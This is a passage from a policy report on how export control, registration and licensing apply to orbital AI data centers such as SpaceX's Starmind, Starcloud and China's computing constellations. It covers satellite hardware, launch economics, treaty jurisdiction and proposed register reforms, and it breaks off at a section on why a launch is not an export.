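# Export controls, registration and licensing for AI computing hardware in orbit

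## AI data centers in orbit and why governments would regulate them

An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose main purpose is to run computer workloads for users, not to relay signals or take pictures. A workload is the program and data that a set of chips is processing at a given time. The workloads that builders want to move into orbit are mostly for artificial intelligence (AI). On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio spectrum to commercial users, approved SpaceX's plan for up to one million such satellites under the name Starmind. Smith (2026) notes in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that several competitors have plans of their own, though the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's.

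States already have three legal tools for satellites and sensitive technology. Export control requires a company to ask permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how to a foreign country or a foreign person. Registration puts a space object on a national list, and the state that keeps the list retains jurisdiction over the object. Licensing gives a company permission to launch or operate, usually with conditions. All three are older than the idea of orbital data centers, and it is unsettled how far they apply to a satellite full of AI chips.

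### What the satellites consist of

In an orbital data center, solar panels generate electricity, chips use it for computation and produce heat, and radiators get rid of the heat. An AI chip is a processor, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), that specializes in the arithmetic AI models need. The computing capacity it provides is called compute. A data center on Earth carries heat away with air or water. Space has no surrounding air or water to absorb the heat, so a satellite has to move it from the chips to the radiators, which are large flat panels that give it off as infrared light.

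SpaceX's first design, AI1, has a wingspan of 70 metres, wider than a jumbo jet's, and a height of 20 metres, according to the company's *Starmind* page. The page lists an average of 120 kilowatts for the computers, which TechSpot (2026) compares with the 140 kilowatts drawn by a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 servers. The satellite would therefore do about as much computing as one rack in a ground data center.

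Lasers link the satellites to one another and to SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which pass the results down to Earth. According to *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), the other large American applicants also intend to send most of their data by laser through a communications constellation (a group of satellites run by one operator as a single system). Without such a relay, a satellite in low orbit can reach a ground station only while passing over it.

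Several companies may contribute to one spacecraft. NVIDIA supplies the computers for its orbital platform and leaves the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch to partners. SpaceX advertises AI1 as open to chips from any vendor. A regulator may therefore have to deal with separate firms, possibly from different countries, that sell the chips, launch them and rent them out.

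Most builders want a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, because a satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends part of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. The plane of a sun-synchronous orbit turns slowly through the year to keep a constant angle to the Sun. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night, crossing the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening, local time. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) explains that the orbital plane then stays perpendicular to the line from Earth to Sun, so the panels have light almost all the time. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, estimates that a panel in this orbit yields three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the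 ground. An orbital data center also needs no grid connection, while a new data center in many parts of the United States may wait up to five years for one.

### What has flown and what companies have only filed

Starcloud, an American start-up, has flown the clearest example so far. Its 60-kilogram Starcloud-1 launched on 2 November 2025 with one Nvidia H100, the first data-center-grade GPU in orbit. Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026) reports that the company used it to train a very small language model, NanoGPT, on the works of Shakespeare, run Google's Gemma model, and search images from the satellite company Capella Space for lifeboats and wildfires. The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (2026) reports that two satellites of 8 kilowatts each are due to fly in 2027 and serve customers that include US government agencies. Starcloud has also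 applied to the FCC for 88,000 satellites totaling 20 gigawatts, more than a million times the combined power of those two.

China has more hardware in orbit. Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit research institute in Hangzhou, leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which began with 12 satellites. Wang and Sheng (2026), in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*, reported for a Zhejiang news site that two more joined on 24 July 2026, one of them with a GPU from the Chinese designer MetaX. The lab wants about a thousand by around 2032. On 14 October a Chinese rocket launched eight computing satellites from the company ADA Space, which eventually aims to have 2,800, according to Deng (2026) in *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*. The two programmes overlap enough that Shi and Christensen list them as one, and they have launched at least 22 satellites in total.

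Not all of these are orbital data centers in the strict sense. One of the July pair is a weather satellite that turns its own observations into forecasts. The other examples that *三体计算星座* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives from the constellation's 20 AI models also involve processing the satellites' own observations: one satellite recognized a fire in northwest China on a routine imaging pass, and three satellites worked together to map water under ice. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats this kind of processing as an early stage, which eases the load on the narrow radio link to the ground, and reserves "Space Cloud AI" for general services to users on Earth. Nothing in orbit yet provides those services at scale. But the same satellite can do both jobs, so a legal definition based on a satellite's main purpose would be hard to apply to a fleet like this one.

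| Project | In orbit, December 2026 | Planned | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud (US) | 1 | 88,000 | Two satellites in 2027; FCC application pending |
| Three-Body and Star Compute (China) | At least 22 | About 1,000 and 2,800, with overlap | Further batches |
| Starmind, SpaceX (US) | 0 | 1,000,000 | First launch in 2027 |
| Project Sunrise, Blue Origin (US) | 0 | 51,600 | FCC application pending |
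| Stampede, Cowboy Space (US) | 0 | 20,000 | FCC application pending |
| Suncatcher, Google with Planet (US) | 0 | 81 in a reference design | First launches as early as 2027 |

The planned figures deserve little weight as forecasts. An application costs far less than a satellite, and the FCC's order gives SpaceX until November 2033 to launch its first. But Starmind now has a computer, Kyber Galaxy, which Nvidia announced on 1 December. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, writes that the platform may also be used in other AI spacecraft. It fits 72 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors into a third of their usual size, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*. A million AI1 satellites would together average 120 gigawatts, while *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) cites a projection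 that all data centers in the United States may need a little over 100 gigawatts by 2035.

### Whether it can pay

Launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today, and the economic argument for orbital data centers depends almost entirely on how far that price falls. A May 2026 model from Forethought compares the five-year cost of one gigawatt of data center capacity on the ground and in orbit. The computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in either place. With power, cooling, buildings and staff, the total on the ground is $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion, depending on the source of electricity. The total in orbit is $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Costs are therefore roughly equal when launch is near $100 per kilogram, though the $100 and $50 cases also assume lighter servers.

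Only SpaceX's Starship rocket looks likely to reach such prices soon. Forethought assumes that the cost of building each of its two stages is spread over the flights that stage makes. If a $90 million vehicle flies ten times, the build cost is $9 million per flight. Operations and refurbishment add $5 million, so launching a 150-tonne payload costs about $93 per kilogram. If SpaceX discards the whole rocket after each flight, the cost is about $475 per kilogram.

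The inability to make repairs is the other large cost. A technician can replace a failed chip on the ground, but in orbit the chip stays out of service, and the share of solar panel and radiator that served it goes unused. Forethought assumes that 9% of compute is lost each year, in line with the failure rate Meta observed in a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. After five years, 0.91⁵, or 62%, of the original capacity is left. The model accounts for the lost 38% by adding 38% to the cost of launch and of all hardware other than chips. Nobody has run enough GPUs in orbit to know whether 9% is right. Radiation and mechanical failures could raise the rate, while the absence of dust and humidity could lower it.

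Setting aside the possibility that AI transforms the economy first, Forethought concludes that orbital data centers will probably not make up a meaningful share of compute before 2030 but could account for much of the new construction during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts are launched during 2031, while in its fast scenario up to 100 gigawatts are operating by the end of 2030. Events since May fit the slow scenario better. As of August, according to The Next Web, SpaceX had not yet flown any Starship twice and hoped to do so at the end of the year or early in 2027.

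Sceptics question the feasibility of orbital data centers as well as the schedule. In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) cites calculations that a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, and warns that sunlight degrades radiators and that repair is difficult. She suspects that companies may be offering investors an "illusion of a solution". Shi and Christensen observe that SpaceX's own share prospectus describes unproven technologies and uncertain commercial viability, in a tone quite unlike that of its FCC application.

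The radiator figure equals about 200,000 square metres, enough to cool a plant of roughly 100 megawatts or more, since an ideal flat panel at 30 °C radiates some 480 watts from each square metre of each face. One 120-kilowatt AI1 satellite needs something like 125 square metres of two-sided panel, and rather more to offset the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. That is large for a satellite but plainly possible. The remaining problem is weight, because the radiators on the International Space Station shed only about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought assumes 175 or better from carbon-fibre designs that no one has flown at this scale. With radiators no better than the station's, orbit would cost $3.5 billion more per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. That would raise the total to $38.5 billion and eliminate the advantage over a data center on the grid.

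Cooling is more a question of cost than of physics, and the sceptics have stronger arguments about launch prices and repairs. Governments need not wait for these disputes to be settled, because the two small satellites that Starcloud has booked for 2027 raise the same legal questions as a million large ones would.

### Training and inference

Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both use the same chips but need very different connections between those chips.

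In a large training run, thousands of GPUs each process a portion of the data. At every step they must exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's parameters, before the next step can begin. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each gradient takes two bytes, one full set is 200 gigabytes. The laser terminals that Starcloud has ordered carry up to 25 gigabits per second, so sending one set from one satellite to the next would take 64 seconds. A run has a great many steps, and with this delay at each one, the chips would be idle most of the time.

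Google's Suncatcher design addresses this problem by flying satellites a kilometre or less apart. Forethought reports that a pair of transceivers at that distance might carry one to two terabits per second, which would cut the wait to about a second. The operator would then have to keep dozens of spacecraft in close formation with their lasers aligned. In the longer term, Starcloud proposes docking large modules to a common spine and wiring them together, which would require assembly in space on a scale that nobody has attempted.

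Inference avoids most of this. A question to a chatbot is a few kilobytes of text, each request is independent of the others, and a satellite with 72 GPUs can hold a large model on its own. A signal from low orbit reaches the ground in only a few milliseconds. Nvidia therefore markets Kyber Galaxy for inference.

Bandwidth between satellites does not, however, limit computing within a single satellite. Starcloud trained its small model on a single chip, and an operator could adapt an existing model to a new purpose on a single rack. ADA Space intends 400 of its 2,800 satellites for training, and in November 2026 ACN Newswire carried the company's announcement, *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026), of test results from a Chinese research academy. Training in orbit will probably stay small for some years, so a rule that applied only above a high threshold of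 training compute would miss most of what these satellites do.

### Why AI policy starts with chips

Governments can control AI chips more easily than AI models or research ideas. A finished model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can easily copy it and send it across a border in minutes, and research ideas spread just as easily. Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the standard case for controlling chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024): large concentrations of chips are detectable, a government can deny chips to particular buyers, their number and performance are measurable, and very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. A government with influence over any of these companies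 can affect who gets compute.

The argument has limits. The number of chips someone has indicates what they could do with AI, but not what they are doing. Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with fewer chips each year. The short list of suppliers can also grow. The MetaX processor on the July satellite shows that China can already put a domestic GPU in orbit, and SpaceX plans to build a chip factory with Tesla.

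AI hardware is harder to smuggle or hide in orbit, because an owner cannot quietly remove GPUs from a satellite and sell them, and launches are hard to conceal. It is also harder to inspect, because inspectors cannot visit. According to Forethought, an orbital data center protects a model's files from theft better than a building does, because it has no staff on site and no ports to plug into, although its ground stations remain open to attack. Forethought also warns that developers might exploit uncertainty over whose law applies in space, and that for some years cheap orbital compute would depend on SpaceX, which both launches the rockets and develops frontier AI models.

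### One chip, two customers

AI chips fall under export control because they are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The term describes what an item can do, regardless of who owns it, so a GPU that a hospital uses only to read X-rays is still dual-use. States generally control items designed for military use, such as missile guidance units, under separate and stricter rules.

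Starcloud-1 shows why it is hard to tell civilian from military computing in orbit. Its one H100 chip ran Gemma, a language model of the kind that powers chatbots, and at other times searched Capella's images for lifeboats. To find a lifeboat, the chip multiplies the numbers in the image by the numbers in a trained model and returns the coordinates of anything that resembles a small boat. The same arithmetic could find warships with a different model, which an operator could upload over an ordinary data link. The coordinates could then go to a naval battery instead of a coastguard, and neither the chip nor the satellite would look any different from outside.

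This worry is practical because processing data in orbit saves time. The Chinese weather satellite produces forecasts in minutes instead of hours because it doesn't have to send raw observations to the ground first. A military that wants to strike a moving target has the same reason to process its images in orbit. Nvidia's list of partners for its space platform includes EIZO, which makes a board for real-time intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

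A state that controls only the hardware must decide who may have a chip before knowing how they will use it. To control that use, the state needs some authority over the operator for as long as the satellite works.

A factory in Taiwan might make the chips for an orbital data center, and an American company might sell them to a satellite builder, perhaps abroad. Export control is the obvious candidate for regulating that sale. The satellite then needs a launch license, and after launch a state enters it in its register. In orbit, it may serve a bank in the morning and a foreign ministry in the afternoon, with only data crossing a border. Its owner may sell it to a company in another country without moving it. Years later it burns up in the atmosphere, or fails and stays in orbit with its chips aboard. Which of export control, registration and licensing applies at each stage, and at which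 stages does none apply?

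## Jurisdiction and registration: which state answers for a satellite

An orbital data center passes over dozens of countries a day, but it is never in any country's territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the foundation for the rest of space law, forbids nations to claim outer space as territory, so a government cannot base its authority over a satellite on the satellite's location. It needs a link to the satellite or to the people who run it. The treaty creates three such links, in Articles VI, VII and VIII. They can lead to different governments, but they usually lead to the same one, which may be why people who write about orbital data centers tend not to distinguish them.

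### Responsibility, liability and jurisdiction

Article VI makes a state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" (a state that has joined the treaty), according to the text reproduced in Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. The treaty doesn't define "appropriate", but the usual reading, according to Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers*, is the state where the operator is registered as a company. The word "continuing" matters for AI hardware because it makes the duty last as long as the satellite works. Each state decides what the supervision must consist of.

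Article VII of the *Outer Space Treaty* makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Such a state is called a launching state, and one satellite can have several. *In orbit*, a survey for the International Bar Association (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026), explains that under a later treaty, the Liability Convention, a launching state pays for damage on Earth whether or not anyone was at fault, but pays for damage in space only if there was fault. Both treaties were written with physical damage in mind. The launching state would owe compensation if a piece of radiator fell through a roof, but if the satellite lost a hospital's records, the hospital could probably rely only on its contract with the operator.

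Under Article VIII, the state that has a space object on its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space, which means the legal power to make and enforce rules for it. Going into space does not affect who owns the object, according to the text of the article printed by the Space Studies Institute. A Japanese company therefore still owns its GPUs on an American-registered satellite, but the United States has jurisdiction over them.

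The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (1975) defines a space object to include its component parts, which also implies that a state with jurisdiction over a satellite has jurisdiction over the chips in it. Exarchou, Vastaroucha and colleagues (2018) argue that registration is the only basis for jurisdiction and control in space. If they are right, an unregistered satellite still has a responsible state under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and a liable state under Article VII, but no state has jurisdiction and control over it under Article VIII.

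### One satellite, several states

Suppose a factory in South Korea builds a computing satellite, a rocket launches it from New Zealand, and a company in Luxembourg operates it.

South Korea has none of the three duties, because building a satellite does not count as launching it and the work takes place on the ground. Unless the South Korean government was involved in the launch, its only authority over the satellite comes from export control, before the factory ships it.

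New Zealand is a launching state because the rocket left from its territory. It is liable for damage for as long as the satellite exists, even if no New Zealander is ever involved with the computers aboard.

Luxembourg must authorize and supervise its company. It is also a launching state if it "procured" the launch, but it's debatable whether a private firm's purchase counts as procurement by Luxembourg. If it does, Luxembourg shares the liability and can register the satellite, which would give it jurisdiction over the hardware. If it doesn't, New Zealand is the only launching state. Because the Convention allows only a launching state to be the state of registry, New Zealand would then have jurisdiction over hardware that Luxembourg is supposed to supervise.

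The UN General Assembly has tried to steer states away from that outcome. Its resolution 62/101, *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008), recommends that in joint launches each object be registered by the state responsible for operating it under Article VI. But the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which keeps the international register, questioned 46 states for *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023) and found that they determine the state of registry in different ways.

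The United States registers satellites without insisting that it launched them. In June 2025 three satellites called Hawk-12A, B and C launched from Rocket Lab's site in New Zealand, and the United States registered them. The covering note, in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025), states that by long-standing practice the country is "not necessarily a launching State" for each object it registers. This practice is hard to reconcile with the Convention's definition, but it fits better with Article VIII of the older Outer Space Treaty, under which jurisdiction depends only on whose registry carries the object. The practical result is sensible, because the government that registers the satellite is then the one best placed to give its operator orders.

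None of this will trouble Starmind at first. SpaceX is an American company that builds its own satellites and launches them on its own rockets from American soil, so all three duties fall on the United States. They come apart more easily when a satellite changes hands in orbit. If Starcloud sold one of its satellites to a Brazilian company, supervision would pass to Brazil as the new operator's state. Liability would stay with the United States, because nothing can change the fact that it launched the satellite. Registration would normally stay there too, since Brazil took no part in the launch and so cannot become the state of registry. Brazil would be supervising a computer over which the United States had jurisdiction, and the two governments would need an agreement about who does what. (The sale may also count as an export, although nothing has moved.)

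### Is there a legal vacuum?

In *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (JURIST, 2026), AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma argues that orbital data centers escape all of these rules. He calls them "Legal Ghost Ships", permanently offshore and out of reach of any audit or subpoena. Some of his premises are stronger than others.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty puts the duty of supervision on the "appropriate" state. Sharma mistakenly reads this as the launching state, but launching states appear in Article VII, on liability. This misreading obscures the most useful feature of Article VI, which is that a company remains under its home government's supervision even when it launches from abroad.

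A further premise, that two laws apply to the same data, is correct. The United States has jurisdiction over a SpaceX satellite, while the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or India's data protection act still covers the personal data of EU or Indian residents. This overlap makes compliance difficult, but it does not leave a legal vacuum. The same overlap arises whenever a European company stores its customers' records in Virginia.

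Sharma also points out that no court on Earth can seize a server in orbit, and that the launching state has no treaty duty to enforce other countries' privacy laws. Both points are right, but they add little to his argument. Courts rarely need the server, because they can order a company to hand over data, fine it, freeze its accounts or act against its ground stations, as they already do when the machine is in another country. Governments normally have no general duty to enforce each other's privacy laws on the ground either.

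The weakest premise is that nobody can easily shut down or sanction orbital systems. *Space race or space divide*, in The Space Review, recounts how commercial satellite operators stopped selling pictures of the region during the conflict between Iran and the United States. The US government pressured the companies and did not have to interfere with any satellite. The essay reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Sharma's, that countries renting computing in orbit will depend on the goodwill of whichever government backs the operator. An orbital data center's home state can easily exert control over it, though other states will struggle to do so.

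Sharma's point about inspection still holds. Officials cannot board a satellite to see what it is running, which makes jurisdiction over it less useful. Sharma proposes building algorithms into the hardware that would report in real time whether the satellite complies with privacy law on Earth. He also wants the UN to designate certain orbits as "International Data Commons", free from the control of any one nation or company. That would take a new treaty, because Article VIII now gives the state of registry the control that he wants to remove.

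Lupi and de Sá e Frade reject the vacuum argument, writing that data centers in orbit operate in a physical vacuum "but not in a regulatory vacuum". They start with the jurisdiction of the state of registry and add national licenses, telecommunications law, cybersecurity law and, for some uses, the EU's AI Act. They concede that how these rules interact is largely untested. Their main point is right, but they go slightly too far in saying that registration also determines which state supervises. Supervision comes from Article VI and follows the operator. In the Luxembourg case, an adviser who checked only the register might send the client to the wrong government.

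A stronger complaint is that a state can have jurisdiction but no rule to apply. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry policy site, notes that the United States licenses launches, the use of radio spectrum and remote sensing, but has no specific regulations for "novel" activities such as AI data centers. The general assumption is that the rules for data centers on the ground also apply in orbit, though many of them are impractical there. Congress could fill this gap in American legislation without any other country's agreement.

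### The digital flag state

Companies that want to sell computing in orbit worry instead about being subject to too many laws. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe, chief legal officer of Aetherflux, an American start-up that plans to build orbital data centers, imagines a New York bank that sends its fraud-detection model to a satellite. Twenty minutes later the satellite is over a country under US sanctions. Yaffe says that "maybe" the bank has exported the model, and he thinks no risk officer will approve the arrangement with that question unsettled.

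He borrows his solution from the law of the sea, under which a ship in international waters is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. Article VIII already does something similar for satellites, and he wants regulators to extend it to the data inside. A satellite licensed in the United States would count as US territory for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data goes up and comes down, as customs rules apply at a port, and not when the satellite passes overhead. In return, operators would have to prove cryptographically that the hardware is isolated and that nobody has tampered with it.

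The rule on satellites passing overhead adds little, because a country's territory does not extend into orbit and the article names no government that claims its data law applies to a satellite just because it flies overhead. The sanctions example is vivid, but it probably describes a problem that cautious lawyers have imagined.

Treating the satellite as national territory would add to the state's jurisdiction over it. Jurisdiction lets a state legislate for an object but does not automatically make the object part of the country, and many statutes apply only "in the United States". Congress has addressed this once before, in patent law, which since 1990 has treated an invention used aboard a US-controlled space object as used within the United States, with some exceptions. A similar provision in a privacy or export statute would give an American bank most of what Yaffe wants.

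The digital flag rule would do much less for a foreign customer. If a hospital in Germany sent patient records to an American satellite for analysis, the rule would make the records subject only to American law from the moment they left the antenna. But the GDPR would still apply to the hospital because it is in Germany, and the United States cannot change that by declaring its satellites to be American soil. The declaration may even make things worse for the hospital. European law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, and Lupi and de Sá e Frade regard it as an open question whether processing on a foreign-registered satellite is such a transfer. If the satellite is legally American soil, the processing is much more likely to count as a transfer, and the hospital would then need legal safeguards that are hard to arrange for automated processing in real time. The Disruptive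 Competition Project also asks whether the EU would accept the licensing country as the relevant jurisdiction, which only the EU can decide.

Satellites also differ from ships in ways that weaken the comparison. An owner can move a ship to another flag with paperwork alone, but a satellite can only be registered by a state that helped to launch it. Yaffe refers sometimes to the state that licenses a satellite and sometimes to the state that registers it, and these may differ. Unlike a ship, which is a single object, a workload in a constellation may move by laser between satellites on different registers within a second. The proposal doesn't explain which state then has jurisdiction over it. Shipowners have also learned to shop for lenient flags, and the restriction to launching states would only partly prevent satellite owners from doing the same.

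### What the Registration Convention requires

Each launching state keeps a national register and decides what goes in it. The state of registry then sends certain details to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps a central register with "full and open access". If a satellite has several launching states, they must agree on which of them will register it.

Article IV of the Registration Convention lists what the UN must receive for each object:

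- the name of the launching state or states
- a designator or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- the basic orbit, meaning the time per circuit (nodal period), the tilt relative to the equator (inclination), and the highest and lowest points (apogee and perigee)
- the "general function" of the object

A state must also report, as far as it can, when an object is no longer in orbit, and it may send additional information. A state outside the Convention can register objects voluntarily under a 1961 General Assembly resolution, as Kenya, Malaysia and Thailand have done.

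The deadline is "as soon as practicable", which each country interprets in its own way. British satellites launched from California on 28 November 2025 were in the register eight weeks later (United Nations, 2026). The American list for May and June 2025 reached the UN at the end of September. China submitted all 179 objects on its list for 2023 on 30 December 2024, when the earliest had been in orbit for almost two years (United Nations, 2025). Denmark entered the satellite *EDISON-1* (2026) on its national register exactly eighteen months after launch. Some delays are presumably deliberate. The American list also includes three satellites with military designations, USA 546, 547 and 548, which had been in orbit since November 2022 but which the United States had not reported before.

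Most satellites are eventually registered, though the share is falling. McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani counted 7,106 registered payloads out of 7,575 launched by the end of 2016, or 93.8%, in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*. UNOOSA's 2023 study gave 15,550 registered out of almost 17,000 satellites, or about 92%. UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* now gives a figure of roughly 85%.

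The drop may be mostly due to slow paperwork rather than a refusal to comply. The satellite industry counted 4,434 satellites launched in 2025, up 65% from 2024, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026). The UN registered a record 2,636 that year, according to a UNOOSA post carried by Gondola. The two numbers don't give a compliance rate, because many of the 2025 registrations were for earlier launches. If about 24,000 satellites have been launched in all, the missing 15% is about 3,600, fewer than were launched in 2025. UNOOSA was also still processing 24 submissions in February 2026, including the American and Chinese lists.

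A smaller group of satellites seems to be permanently missing from the international register. No state registered NSS-6 or NSS-7, two important satellites, which DIPublico attributes to a gap in the rules. In other cases, it suggests that the cause may be a mixture of oversight and intent.

Orbital data centers would strain the registration system much further. At the 2025 rate, the UN would take about 380 years to register a million satellites. The United States gives each Starlink satellite its own line in a table, and its list covering two months already runs to more than thirty pages. Automation would easily handle the clerical work, but each line would still contain no more information than it does now.

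### A computing satellite in the register

One line in the American list for June 2025 reads, in full: 2025-138A; Hawk-12C; 26 June 2025; Rocket Lab Launch Complex, New Zealand; 95.06 minutes; 97.43 degrees; 531 km; 512 km; C. The final C is the satellite's general function, for which the United States uses five codes, A to E. C covers "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications".

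The Hawk satellites locate radio transmitters on the ground, a service that armed forces buy. They have the same letter C as Starlink's internet satellites, Amazon's Kuiper satellites and the three satellites that stayed off the list for nearly three years.

Starcloud-1 would look no different in this format. The table has room for its launch date, its orbit, and a code, either C or A (spacecraft that investigate new techniques). It has no column for the Nvidia H100 the satellite was built to carry. SatNOGS's *STARCLOUD-1*, an entry in a database run by volunteers with radio antennas, lists the chip, the satellite's weight and the kind of work it does.

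The entry is thin as much by American choice as because of the Convention's limits. China uses a longer form with free text, and the level of detail varies widely. For Qilu-2 and Qilu-3, a pair of imaging satellites from 2023, it lists laser communications and "smart payloads" and includes a paragraph on their uses in farming and disaster prevention. The listed function of one small satellite is to broadcast the school song of Nantong High School. For the entire Tianmu-1 series, the function is blank. The column for the owner or operator mostly contains the word "China" or nothing, and only occasionally a company's name.

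Even a careful description of a satellite's function would be out of date once the operator uploaded a model for a different job. Resolution 62/101 suggests reporting a change of function, but only after a satellite has passed to a new supervisor. If the same company switches its GPUs from running chatbots to finding warships, no UN text clearly calls for the company or its government to report the change.

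### A fuller entry

States could add much to their registers without amending the Convention, which lets each state decide what its national register contains. A national law is therefore enough to make companies disclose almost anything. Denmark's entry for EDISON-1 already includes the operator's street address and company number. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation *Registration of space objects* requires launch licensees to file the standard details within 30 days of a launch. The agency could ask for more, but since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, American agencies have had less freedom to make rules that Congress has not clearly authorized. A duty on launch licensees would also not cover an American satellite launched from foreign soil on a foreign company's rocket.

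A General Assembly recommendation can get states to report the same information in the same units, but it is not binding, and resolution 62/101 states that it neither interprets nor amends the Convention. States would have to amend Article IV to make reporting a new item compulsory. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties have accepted it, but it binds only those that accept it, so China or the United States could decline and continue reporting as before.

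| Addition | Smallest legal change that would produce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing as a stated function | None; a state can write it in today | An imaging satellite with GPUs may list only imaging |
| Electrical power for computing | National law to collect it; General Assembly recommendation for a common unit | Says little about how efficient the chips are |
| Type and number of chips | National law to collect it; General Assembly recommendation for a common format | Trade and military secrets |
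| Operator | None; the longer UN form has a column for it | Whoever flies the satellite may not control the computing |
| Change of operator | National law; resolution 62/101 already recommends reporting it | Misses leases |
| Confidential annex, kept nationally | National law | Other states cannot see it |
| Confidential annex, kept in the UN register | Treaty amendment | Conflicts with open access |
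| Any of these as a duty on states | Treaty amendment | Binds only states that accept it |

The easiest improvement is for states to identify computing as a function when they register a satellite. They must already report its "general function", and it is hard to argue that a letter code that also covers weather satellites conveys the function of an orbital data center. The United States could add a letter F for computing within a month. States should be able to list computing alongside other functions, because many of China's satellites both take pictures and process them.

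Power is the next most useful item. It sets a ceiling on how much computing a satellite can do, it doesn't go out of date when Nvidia renames its products, and companies already advertise it, as SpaceX does for AI1. Power alone can mislead, however, since newer chips do more arithmetic with each watt, so a regulator would want the chip type and number as well. Because nobody can yet replace chips in orbit, a list made at launch would remain an upper limit for the satellite's whole life. (If companies start docking new modules to old ones, each module will need an entry of its own.)

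A satellite's operator can be harder to identify than it seems. Suppose a company leases all 72 GPUs on a satellite to a foreign firm for five years, and only the foreign firm holds the keys needed to load software. The register would show no change, because the satellite would have the same owner and flight controllers, but the foreign firm would now decide what the chips run, which is a major change for AI policy. A useful entry would therefore name both the party that steers the spacecraft and the party that can load programs onto the chips, and would need updating when either changed.

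Secrecy is the most serious obstacle. A company may not want competitors to know exactly what it flies, and a military certainly won't. States could put the sensitive details in a confidential annex and keep it at home or exchange it under a separate agreement. The annex could not go in the UN register without an amendment to the Convention, because Article III requires open access to the information there. States could also publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short string computed from the document that reveals nothing about its contents if the document includes a long random number. If a dispute arose years later, the state could produce the annex and anyone could confirm that it had not changed since launch, though not that it was true, because the Convention provides no means of checking entries.

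States have some leverage to get better registry entries from other states. Masson-Zwaan and Martinez, in *The need to improve registration practices in the context of space traffic*, suggest making registration a condition of market access, so that an unregistered satellite could not serve customers in the country concerned. They also want uniform practice for large constellations. The proposed EU Space Act contains a similar condition on market access. As Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe the draft, certain data providers could supply data from space in the EU only if it came from objects in a Union registry. It is unclear whether that would cover a chatbot's answers, and the text may still change. But because the EU market is so large, such a condition could probably get more detail from operators than a UN recommendation would. In September 2025, UNOOSA presented a *Toolkit on Good Registration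 Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025), and guidance of that kind would be a good place for a standard description of computing satellites.

### A register of satellites is not a register of chips

Even a perfect satellite register would omit most of what chip policy covers. It lists space objects, and each entry links an object to a state from launch until the object burns up. A chip register would list individual processors by serial number and record each sale from the factory onward, and nearly all the chips in it would be on the ground. Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed an international register of this kind in their 2024 paper on computing power, with producers and sellers reporting each transfer.

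A government can use the satellite register to find out which state has jurisdiction over a computer in orbit, but not how much compute a company has in total, because most of that compute is in buildings on the ground. A chip register could give the total, but a GPU's serial number alone doesn't show which state has jurisdiction over it once it is in space.

Linking them would be simple in principle. When a builder installs a chip, the chip register would record the satellite's designator as the chip's last known location, and the satellite's entry would refer to the chip's serial number. With 72 GPUs on each of a million satellites, there would be 72 million links, which would be a lot to put in a diplomatic note but easy to store in a database. The link would matter most when the satellite's paperwork is in order but the chips' paperwork is not. A state could register a satellite on time,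 with the correct orbit, operator and GPU count, and the entry still would not show that the builder had bought the GPUs from a smuggler.

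## Export: whether a chip launched into orbit has left the country

Export controls are supposed to prevent that kind of purchase. But American law, which applies to nearly all the leading AI chips, does not count a launch into orbit as an export, even though the chip leaves the country. A change of ownership in orbit can count as an export, but only if the satellite itself is transferred.

### Why a launch is not an export

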